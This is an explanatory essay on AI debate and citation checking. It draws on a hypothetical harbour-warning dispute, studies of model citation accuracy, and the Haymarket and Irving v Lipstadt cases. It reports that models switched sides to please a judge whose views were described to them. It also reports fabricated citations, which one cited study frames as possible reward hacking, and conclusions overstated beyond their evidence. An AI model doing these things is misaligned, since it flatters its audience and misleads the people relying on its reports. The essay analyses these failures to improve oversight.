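A common check is to run the debate again with the sides swapped. Suppose Grok argues that the warning arrived and Claude argues that it didn't, and then they switch sides. If the judge decides both times that the warning arrived, the verdict doesn't depend on which model argued for it. If Grok wins both times, the judge has probably picked the better debater, and the verdicts are weak evidence about whether the warning arrived.

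Swapping sides can't remove a lean that both models share. If Grok and Claude would each answer "yes" when asked directly, the model arguing "no" in each run is arguing against its own answer. "Yes" could win twice for that reason alone, and a judge with the same lean would make that more likely.

In the turn-taking debates, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. Swapping sides doesn't correct for speaking order. If both debaters wrote at the same time, the experimenter can correct for it by reversing the order of their arguments. When debaters take turns, each reply depends on the previous one, so the experimenter can only run a new debate with the other side opening.

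The alternative to assigning sides is open debate, in which one debater picks an answer and its opponent has to defend the other. The choice might show what the model would have answered anyway, but Carro and colleagues found that it also depends on the audience. When they described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief, the model often switched to the position the judge would like. Without that description, models rarely switched. A chatbot with information about its audience's politics may choose its side in the same way.

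If the models choose their own sides and both prefer "yes", there is no debate unless someone assigns one of them to argue "no", which makes the contest uneven again.

It would help to ask each model the question several times before the debate, with no persona or side assigned, and to publish the answers next to the arguments. *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?* (Spinelli and Carro) describes a public demonstration, based on the experiment, in which two AI debaters receive opposing positions on a user's question and an AI judge evaluates them. A user who first asked the same models the question would know which debater, if either, was arguing against its own answer.

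### Two personas of one model

When one model plays both debaters, swapping their sides can only show how the personas affect the answers. The maritime historian and the sceptical journalist draw on the same training, with the same gaps and mistakes. If the model is wrong about how telegraph offices kept time, both may repeat the error, and the journalist is unlikely to correct the historian.

Independent sources are valuable because their errors have no common origin. Suppose two witnesses each give the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in five. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in 25, but if they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong on one in five and the second witness adds nothing. Two personas of one model are much closer to sharing all their errors than to making independent ones.

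Agreement between two such personas is therefore like agreement between the three newspapers that repeat the harbour master's memoir. But the second persona adds something if it finds a document the first left out, because a reader can examine that document without relying on either persona.

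## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A cited document can help a reader only if it contains what the debater attributes to it. The reader has to check that the source exists, opens, concerns the right subject, and states or implies the claim, and that any quotation keeps its original meaning. These checks get harder in roughly that order. A program can test a web address in a second, but judging a quotation in context may require reading the whole document.

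### Five checks on a citation

A cited source may not exist, because a model writes references, like the rest of its text, by predicting what is plausible. In the harbour debate, a persona might cite a letter from the telegraph clerk that nobody wrote. *GauntletScore* (2026) mentions a California appeals court that sanctioned an attorney $5,000 over a citation to a nonexistent case. By November 2026, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases, in more than 40 countries, involving AI-fabricated or suspect material.

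A source may be real even if the reader can't open it. Websites remove pages, charge for access or block automated visitors, and many historical records exist only on paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier research that found over 70% of the web addresses in the Harvard Law Review no longer led to the original material. Being unable to open a source is not evidence for or against the claim.

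A citation can also lead to a real source that is the wrong one. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 104 rough descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", into full references. With web search alone, the model got details wrong in 6.7% of cases, for example by changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying entries straight from a database removed these errors, but 15.7% of the references still led to the wrong paper because the descriptions were ambiguous. Similarly, a debater in the harbour example could give an accurate reference to another port's telegraph register.

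A source can cover the right subject without supporting the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum. The sentence cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. Support can also be implicit. Neither the register nor the log states that the ship left 20 minutes after the warning was delivered, but together they imply it.

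The version of a document matters too. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case from 2014 in which a dead woman's sister claimed a payment from the Social Security Fund. The law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that read the current text cited the correct section but wrongly awarded the sister the money. If the harbour master had revised his memoir for a second edition, a debater could make the same mistake.

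Quotations need a further check, because accurate words can mislead. Suppose a newspaper wrote, "The harbour master insists that no warning reached the port." A debater who quotes only "no warning reached the port" presents the harbour master's denial as the newspaper's own finding. Some debate experiments use a program to check that the exact words appear in the article. That program would accept this quotation but reject a harmless misquotation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) lists small errors in lawyers' original briefs, including the quotation "so theoretical and broad" where the source has "so abstract and sweeping".

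### Citation precision and recall

Researchers summarise the results of such checks with two percentages. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their citations. Suppose a debater writes a paragraph with these four claims:

| Claim | Cited source | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The telegraph office delivered a storm warning at 14:10. | Telegraph register | Yes |
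| The harbour master read it before the ship sailed. | Telegraph register | No, it records only the delivery |
| Port rules obliged him to hold ships after a warning. | None | |
| He later denied that any warning had reached him. | Memoir and one newspaper article | Yes, both do |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%.

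The debater could raise precision without finding new evidence. Deleting the register citation from the second claim would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Adding the other two newspaper articles to the last claim would raise precision to 5/6, or 83%, although both articles only repeat the memoir.

A paragraph can get perfect scores and still be false. If a debater wrote only that no warning reached the harbour master, and cited the memoir and all three articles, precision and recall would both be 100% and every citation would pass all five checks. That would establish that the memoir and the articles contain the claim, but they could all be wrong.

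Some studies use "recall" and "precision" differently. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compare the sections of law a model cites with the sections the court relied on. The best models cited 69% to 88% of the court's sections (recall), but the court had used only 39% to 61% of the sections they cited (precision). The low precision means the models cited more law than the court did, and some of the extra sections may still support what the models wrote.

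### Whether cited web addresses exist

Rao and colleagues measured how often AI systems cite web addresses that don't work. They examined answers to research questions from ten systems from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also collected 168,021 addresses from the answers three 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave to experts' questions in 32 fields.

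When an address failed, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none. Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of addresses failed, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated by this definition. The archive misses some real pages, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a model invented the address.

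Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated an average of 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. But that average covers only two agents, which differed greatly. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question and hallucinated 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and hallucinated 3.5%. Among the 32 fields, theology had the highest share of failed addresses, at 11.4%, and business had the lowest, at 5.4%.

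These errors are easy to correct. Rao and colleagues gave the three models from the larger test a tool called urlhealth, which checks an address and looks for an archived copy, so they could replace bad addresses before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because websites blocked it. It also checks only whether a page exists, so a model could replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

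A model that answers from memory has no search results to cite. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased that rate in the trained assistants but not in the original text predictors. A debate rule that requires a source for every claim could therefore lead to more invented sources if the debaters can't search.

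The newest models rarely invent sources in at least one field. In the Thai legal test, published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections of law it cited. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Unlike statutes, however, papers in a port archive may be neither numbered nor well indexed.

### Working links, unsupported claims

A working link is little evidence that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most released between August 2025 and March 2026. Each model, running as an agent, searched the web and wrote cited reports answering research questions drawn from a set of 130. A program then split each report into claims, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. A judge model decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported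 the facts in the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
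| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links and nearly the most relevant pages, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. A reader who clicked on a few of its citations and skimmed the pages would probably be too confident in its claims.

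The cited sources supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models could search more. The researchers varied how many times GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could use their search tools. The judge found support for 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims with two uses, 45.9% with ten, and 16.7% with 150. Claude's rate fell more slowly, from 80.0% with two uses to 57.9% with 150. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts as the number of sources grows. If so, a debater allowed to search for longer could have more documents to cite but describe them less accurately.

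The absolute figures may be too low. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to cover. These choices are less likely to explain why the figures fell as searches increased from two to 150, because the method stayed the same.

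Newer models still make unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* cites Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models add such claims when they summarise a given document. On 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six AI systems, including OpenAI's Astra, papers related to a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that one of these papers closely matched the question.

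A source can also support only a weaker version of a claim. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". One report concluded that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training models on data from several institutions, when the evidence showed only that it could reduce the problem. They tested seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's main conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence. For Gemini Deep Research, the worst of the seven, the share was 85% to 93%.

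These scores came from a judge model, and when it found a material overstatement, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time. But overstatement was worse on questions where the system had to choose between two options, as the judge of a debate must. A debater with an assigned side has even more reason to drop a qualification.

### Where the errors enter

Some models cite many pages without opening them. In one set of reports, Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search results, which in Luna's case were mostly short extracts. Supplying the full documents and telling the models to match their claims to the evidence helped much more together than either did alone. With both, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

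Other errors arise as information passes between models. A research system may use a searcher to find and condense web pages, a researcher to write notes from them, and an orchestrator to assemble the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three such systems on 20 research tasks in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. Nvidia's AI-Q uses a leading model as orchestrator and a small open-weight model as researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 and its smaller versions, and TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout. The GPT-5 models and gpt-oss-20b date from August 2025.

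For each unsupported sentence in a report, the researchers compared what the orchestrator wrote with the material it had received. If the orchestrator had copied its material faithfully and kept the citations, they repeated the comparison one step further back.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
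| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations for information that appeared in its material. In TrajectoryKit, most were fabrications, often an invented statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. The method may overstate the orchestrator's share of errors, because it traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes, but the method attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the reports to it.

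Short extracts copied from single pages were much more reliable than the notes, and only 3.8% contained mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had a similar effect on recall. The standard error of each recall figure was three to four points, so gains of about five points are uncertain. Still, the results of both studies support giving a debater the original passages instead of another model's summary.

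### PolitiFact's review of Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched on 27 October 2025, with articles written or revised by Grok. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, Tuquero (2025) reviewed some of these articles for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Many were almost identical to Wikipedia's. Where the text differed, PolitiFact found additions that had no references, had references that didn't support them, or were misleading or opinionated.

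The article on the Canadian singer Feist stated that her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs, which predates his death. The link led to a real page about Canadian music, so it might pass a quick check that the source exists and is on topic. The article on the "culminating point", an idea from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, cited the wrong chapter of his book. The article about Monday was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had none of its 22 references. The article on Adele's song "Hello" cited several Instagram videos that repeated information without giving a source.

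PolitiFact chose examples and did not measure how often such errors occur, so the review can't show whether Grokipedia is less accurate than the systems in the other studies. The review also wrongly criticized Grokipedia for stating that the Nobel Prize in Physics is traditionally the first presented at the ceremony, and PolitiFact published a correction on 5 December 2025.

### Checking citations with a second model

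The label "Fact-checked by Grok", which appears on many Grokipedia articles, offers little reassurance when Grok also wrote the text. A separate model can check citations more systematically. In a procedure Leung and colleagues tested, the checker receives a claim and the text of the cited page. It is told to check whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear on the page and whether anything there contradicts them. It answers 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and explains its decision.

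The researchers tested eight checkers, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, on 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or exaggerating a number. The checkers rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the plainest. They were much worse at recognising citations that did support their claims, and rejected 18% to 47% of these, depending on the model.

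A checker that wrongly rejects good citations can make a debater look much less accurate than it is. Suppose 80% of a debater's citations support its claims, and the checker rejects 30% of those by mistake. Even if it catches every bad citation, it will report that only 56% support the claims. If the judge model in *Cited but Not Verified* was similarly strict, some of the claims it counted as unsupported were in fact supported.

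Different checkers can also give very different results for the same text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied five checkers to the same cited answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the stricter checkers rejected good citations. The checkers generally agreed on which citations had support but disagreed about which ones to flag. Two debaters' citation scores are therefore comparable only if the same checker produced both.

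Goo and colleagues propose a way to limit how many bad citations get through. People first label a set of citations by hand, and the checker gives each one a score, with low scores meaning weak support. If *n* of the labelled citations are unsupported and the aim is to miss no more than a share *α* of bad citations, the cut-off is the score in position *k* among those *n*, counting from the lowest:

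*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 99 unsupported citations and a target of missing at most 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The system flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th, and on average it catches at least 90% of the unsupported ones. It will flag some supported citations too, so a person has to read the flagged passages. The guarantee holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones, and a cut-off based on scientific papers might not work for telegraph registers and memoirs.

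## Why accurate citations can leave a fact in dispute

Even if every citation in the harbour debate passes all five checks, the debaters can still disagree about whether the warning reached the harbour master before the ship sailed. The newspapers copied the memoir, the harbour master may have forgotten or lied, each debater chose what to cite, and someone may have thrown away the document that would have settled the question. The same documents may also fit more than one account.

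### How much five sources are worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much agreement between sources is worth. For a claim that is either true or false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ*

LR stands for likelihood ratio, the chance that a source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would make the claim if it were false. If a harbour master would deny receiving a warning 75% of the time when none had come and 25% of the time when one had, his denial has an LR of 3 in favour of "no warning".

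If a fourth newspaper repeats the memoir, five documents contain the denial. With even starting odds and a ratio of 3 for each document, five independent documents would make the odds against a warning 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, a 99.6% probability that there was no warning. But the newspapers would have printed the harbour master's denial whether or not it was true. Once the memoir is counted, each article therefore has a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

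Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the warning had come, hearing one source's answer would not help you predict another's. The formula also requires opening odds and a ratio for every source, and historians can rarely measure either. In practice, wrongly assuming independence causes the largest errors. The table shows the effect for five sources that agree, assuming that each is right 75% of the time and that they are either all independent or all copies of one source.

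| Chance that all five copy one source | Odds in favour of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 |
| 1% | 70 to 1 |
| 10% | 11 to 1 |
| 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

A reader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the five sources share an origin should therefore put the odds at about 11 to 1. Finding out where the newspapers got their story would help more than finding a sixth newspaper.

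Double counting can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the telegraph register favours "the warning arrived in time" by 12 to 1, and the memoir counts against it by 3 to 1. Together they give odds of 12 ÷ 3, or 4 to 1, that the warning arrived in time. A judge who counted the memoir and the original three articles as four independent denials would divide 12 by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and conclude, at about 7 to 1, that it did not.

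Copying often leaves traces. If all the articles appeared after the memoir and misspell the ship's name in the same way, they probably depend on it. Circular citation is harder to spot, because the link works and the cited story supports the claim. A Wikipedia article might state without a source that the harbour master read the telegram, a journalist might repeat this, and an editor might then add the journalist's story to the Wikipedia article as its source. Wikipedia's verifiability policy is meant to prevent such loops by forbidding editors to cite Wikipedia, sites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. An AI debater may have no such rule. Since many Grokipedia articles are almost identical to Wikipedia's, a debater that cites both may be citing one text twice.

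### A belief with hundreds of citations

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg traced how a medical claim came to look established. The claim was that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

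Ten of the papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6%. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The remaining seven patients had five affected fibres or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. The laboratory that published the supportive papers had also published contrary results. One of the papers reporting those results was never again cited by the laboratory, which cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

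Most of the growth came from papers with no data on the question. By 2007 there were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. Greenberg also counted the citation chains between papers, and 95% of them passed through four review articles by a single research group. Some claims were stated with more certainty when later papers cited them. One paper had suggested that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits come first.

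The effect did not require misquotation, however. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities, papers that a search-engine method ranks as central. His result concerns why people believed the claim. He did not test whether it was true, and people would have had poor grounds for believing it even if later experiments had confirmed it.

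A debater could cite dozens of these papers accurately. A program that compared each sentence with the cited page would approve a citation to a review article, because the review does state the claim. A reader would have to trace the citations back to the experiments to learn that the support came from four papers by one laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data, and all had weaknesses in method, so multiplying four ratios would overstate the strength of the evidence.

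Similar patterns exist in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examined the citations in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two popular figures about food and water, following each chain of citations to its last document and recording whether that document made the claim and, if so, whether it gave a source.

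### Chosen evidence and lost records

Debaters also select their evidence and, unlike most scientists, they are instructed to. Suppose the port archive holds 40 letters that bear on the warning, and each has a 75% chance of favouring the true answer. About ten will favour the false one. A debater assigned to the false answer can quote five of those ten accurately, and a judge who took them for a fair sample would calculate odds of 243 to 1 in favour of the false answer. But a debater could almost always find five letters that favour its assigned answer, whether or not that answer was true, so the judge learns very little from seeing them. An opponent who can search the same archive can correct this by quoting from the other thirty.

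An argument from silence gets weaker as more of the records are lost. Suppose the harbour office kept a book of incoming messages, its clerk entered 95% of them, and the book has no entry for the telegram. If the whole book survives, the missing entry favours the view that the telegram never arrived by 20 to 1. If half the pages have burned, a telegram that did arrive would have no surviving entry 52.5% of the time, so the lack of an entry favours non-arrival by only about 2 to 1. A debater who cites the book accurately but doesn't mention the fire leaves out most of what the judge needs.

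More documents don't help if they fit both accounts equally well. We would expect the same register and log whether the harbour master read the telegram and ignored it or left it unopened on his desk. To choose between the accounts, a historian needs a different kind of record, such as a receipt with the harbour master's signature and the time.

### The Haymarket trial on Wikipedia

On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago. The bomb and the gunfire that followed killed seven police officers and at least four civilians. A jury convicted eight anarchists, although the state never identified the bomber, and Illinois hanged four of them. Most historians have since regarded the trial as a miscarriage of justice.

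Wikipedia's article stated that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing". In *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia*, Messer-Kruse (2012), a historian at Bowling Green State University, describes his attempts to correct this. He had become interested in the trial when a student asked what the court had talked about for six weeks if there was no evidence. The trial record lists 118 witnesses, some of whom described secret meetings to plan attacks on police stations. Chemists testified that a bomb from one anarchist's home was similar in composition to a fragment from a dead officer's body.

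Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012) dates his first attempt to 2009. He deleted the claim and cited the testimony, which the Library of Congress had published online, along with his own peer-reviewed article. Editors restored the sentence within minutes. They told him that Wikipedia relies on secondary sources, such as published books, and that he should not replace a view held by most sources with a minority view. They later added the word "credible", so that the sentence said the prosecution had offered no credible evidence. Two years later, after his book on the trial came out, he made a small edit, which was reversed after five minutes. An editor explained that if all historians but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would report that most historians wrote that it was green.

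Some Wikipedia editors remember the dispute differently. In comments on a report by Skomorokh (2012) in *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder*, they point out that Messer-Kruse had cited a blog, made only about two dozen edits and ignored basic rules, and that the article had since incorporated his research. Both accounts may be right about the blog, because the historian Nathaniel Knight writes in *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* that the citations led through Messer-Kruse's personal blog to the transcript.

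Messer-Kruse was right about the original sentence. It concerned whether the prosecution offered evidence in court, and the transcript records what happened there. Later books could not outweigh the testimony on that point, even all 1,530 titles in the Haymarket bibliography he mentions. Adding "credible" changed the claim to one that the transcript can't settle alone.

It is less clear that earlier historians had ignored the record. Palmer (2013), in *Some Thoughts on Retrying the Haymarket Martyrs*, replies that they had used long defence and prosecution summaries, which included much verbatim testimony, and that a well-known website on the case draws extensively on the transcript. Palmer had not yet read Messer-Kruse's two books when he wrote this. *The Trial of the Haymarket Anarchists*, a hostile 2016 review of those books in the magazine *Against the Current*, concedes that most historians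 had not consulted the full transcript.

The same review shows how two readers can cite one transcript accurately and disagree about what happened. The prosecution argued that the anarchists had planned the attack at a meeting the night before. Its witness Gottfried Waller testified to a plan to bomb police stations and shoot the officers as they ran out. According to the reviewer, Messer-Kruse's discussion of Waller stops at page 111 of the transcript, but the cross-examination continues for another 28 pages. In those pages Waller said that nobody at the meeting expected the police to come to the Haymarket and that the group had not prepared for a fight there. Bernhardt Schrade, who was also at the meeting, remembered no talk of bombs.

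The witnesses had reasons to help the state. William Seliger escaped prosecution by testifying that a defendant had been making bombs. Waller admitted that the police captain Michael Schaack had paid his rent and helped him off an employers' blacklist. Messer-Kruse, by the reviewer's account, gives more weight to the danger that other anarchists would kill anyone who informed on them. If he is right, testifying was dangerous and the witnesses deserve more trust, but if the reviewer is right, several of them had the same motive to shape their stories, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

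Schaack later wrote a book about the case, and LAWCHA's *Haymarket on Trial* (2012), an exchange on the site of an association of labour historians, shows two historians arguing over whether to trust it. Rosemary Feurer objects that Schaack was an instrument of repression who portrayed anarchist women as savages, and another contributor notes that Chicago's own police superintendent called the book a fabrication. Messer-Kruse replies that he uses only the investigators' notes reproduced in the book, not Schaack's narrative. Feurer accepts that the book is a legitimate source for some purposes, but points out that one defendant disputed the statement it attributes to him. Because Schaack was the chief investigator and wrote the book after the executions, its agreement with the prosecution's case is hardly independent evidence.

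Palmer suspects Messer-Kruse of confusing the historian's role with the lawyer's, which is to offer whatever evidence supports one position. An AI debater with an assigned side has the lawyer's role by design, so its opponent must supply the evidence it leaves out.

### Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt

In the Haymarket dispute, one author cited original documents to challenge the accepted account. David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, did the same in his books. He is not the Irving who proposed AI debate. In *Denying the Holocaust*, the American historian Deborah Lipstadt called him a Holocaust denier who bent evidence to fit his politics. He sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel in England. The Jewish Virtual Library explains that defendants in English libel cases must prove that what they wrote is true.

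Counting citations would have favoured Irving. He had written more than 30 books, many with respected publishers, and the judge acknowledged that he had spent an enormous amount of time on research. Lipstadt warned in her book that deniers rely on readers who have no access to the documents or don't make the effort to check them.

For the defence, the Cambridge historian Richard Evans and his research assistants traced Irving's references back to the documents, as he recalls in his lecture *The Holocaust in Court* (Evans, 2003). One disputed document was the telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. An entry for 30 November 1941 records a call about a transport of Jews from Berlin and the words "no liquidation". Irving had presented it as evidence that Hitler ordered that Jews not be killed. The entry is genuine, but it concerns a single transport and does not mention Hitler,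 and Himmler's appointment diary shows that the call came before his meeting with Hitler that day.

A reader who looked up the log would have noticed the single transport, but would also have needed the diary to learn that the meeting came too late to explain the call. Even a careful check of a citation against its source would not have revealed that second problem.

The direction of an author's mistakes is also evidence. Honest slips should help an argument about as often as they harm it, so ten honest slips would all help it only about once in a thousand times. A run of one-sided errors therefore suggests either deceit or a strong wish to believe, but finding one requires comparing many references. Lipstadt's book also accused Irving of applying a double standard by demanding absolute documentary proof of German guilt while accepting circumstantial evidence against the Allies. Judges of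 a debate can check for a double standard by asking whether a debater would accept its own evidence if the other side had offered it.

The trial took 32 days, and on 11 April 2000 the judge found for the defendants. The archive site *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt* quotes his conclusion that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence". The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal the following year.

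The judge (Gray, in *Trial Judgement*) stressed that he would assess only Irving's conduct as a historian in the light of the available evidence, and that findings about the Nazi regime were a task for historians. The court did not rule on whether the Holocaust happened, which documents, physical remains and testimony had established long before. It could answer the narrower question about Irving's conduct because his books could be compared with the documents they cited.

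### Verifiability, source criticism and testimony

An editor who knew only that a lone author was citing archives against the consensus could not have told Messer-Kruse's correction from Irving's distortions. Wikipedia's verifiability policy is meant for people in that position. Under the policy as it stood in 2024, editors may add only what a reliable source has already published, even if they are sure that something else is true. Where reliable sources disagree, the article gives each view its due weight. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources. Editors may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion, so they could report what the telegraph register and the memoir contain, but not infer that the harbour master lied.

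An older version of Wikipedia's verifiability policy, quoted in The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, described the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* gives the practical reason for this standard. Editors who would otherwise fight over what is true can leave the decision to third parties they trust. The essay also acknowledges that those third parties may be wrong.

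Knight sides with Wikipedia. He accepts that one unchecked error can enter an authoritative book and be repeated for decades, and that only going back to the original sources will remove it. But he wants historians, not untrained volunteers, to judge such corrections, and he expects this to take three to five years. Without the rule, he argues, Holocaust deniers and conspiracy theorists would take full advantage. In a note from 2015 or later, he adds that Wikipedia's article cites Messer-Kruse's book but mostly keeps to the traditional account.

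Knight's defence is convincing for an encyclopedia, whose readers want to know what experts think, but the same rule is a poor one for a debate meant to find out whether the experts are right. A judge that always followed the majority of published sources would have kept the false sentence about Haymarket, and there would have been no point in holding the debate.

Source criticism begins with the individual document. For the telegraph register, a historian would ask whether the clerk wrote the entry at 14:10 or filled it in that evening, and whether he might have wanted to hide a late delivery. For the memoir, the historian would ask how long after the storm the harbour master wrote it and what he stood to lose by admitting that he had been warned. An admission would have been stronger evidence than his denial because it would have been against his interest. The answers amount to rough likelihood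 ratios, which the formula requires but cannot supply.

In source criticism, a document can be unreliable on one question and useful on another. Schaack's book, for example, may be worthless on the character of anarchists but useful for the text of a police note. Palmer makes a similar point about a defence witness, Dr Taylor. The prosecution argued that Taylor could not have seen what he described from where he stood. Palmer argues that even if Taylor was wrong about that, his evidence about bullet marks could still be true. The weakness of the method is that it depends on judgement. Palmer and Messer-Kruse, both professional labour historians, disagree about which witnesses to believe.

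Philosophers have asked the more basic question of why anyone should believe what other people report. David Hume, who is quoted in a note to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He thought that testimony deserves trust only as far as experience shows that witnesses of that kind are reliable, and that less likely events require more reliable witnesses. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are right to believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. He observed that trust is strongest in children, who have the least experience of whether others tell the truth.

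In the harbour debate, a follower of Hume would want to know how often the telegraph clerk's entries had proved correct. A follower of Reid would accept the entry until the opponent gave a reason to doubt it. Reid's approach is more practical, because nobody can establish the record of every clerk. An adversarial debate also makes it safer, because the opponent has a motive to look for reasons to doubt. But this protection depends on how good the opponent is. If neither debater knows that clerks sometimes filled in the register at the end of the day, nobody will challenge the entry.

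### What a citation does settle

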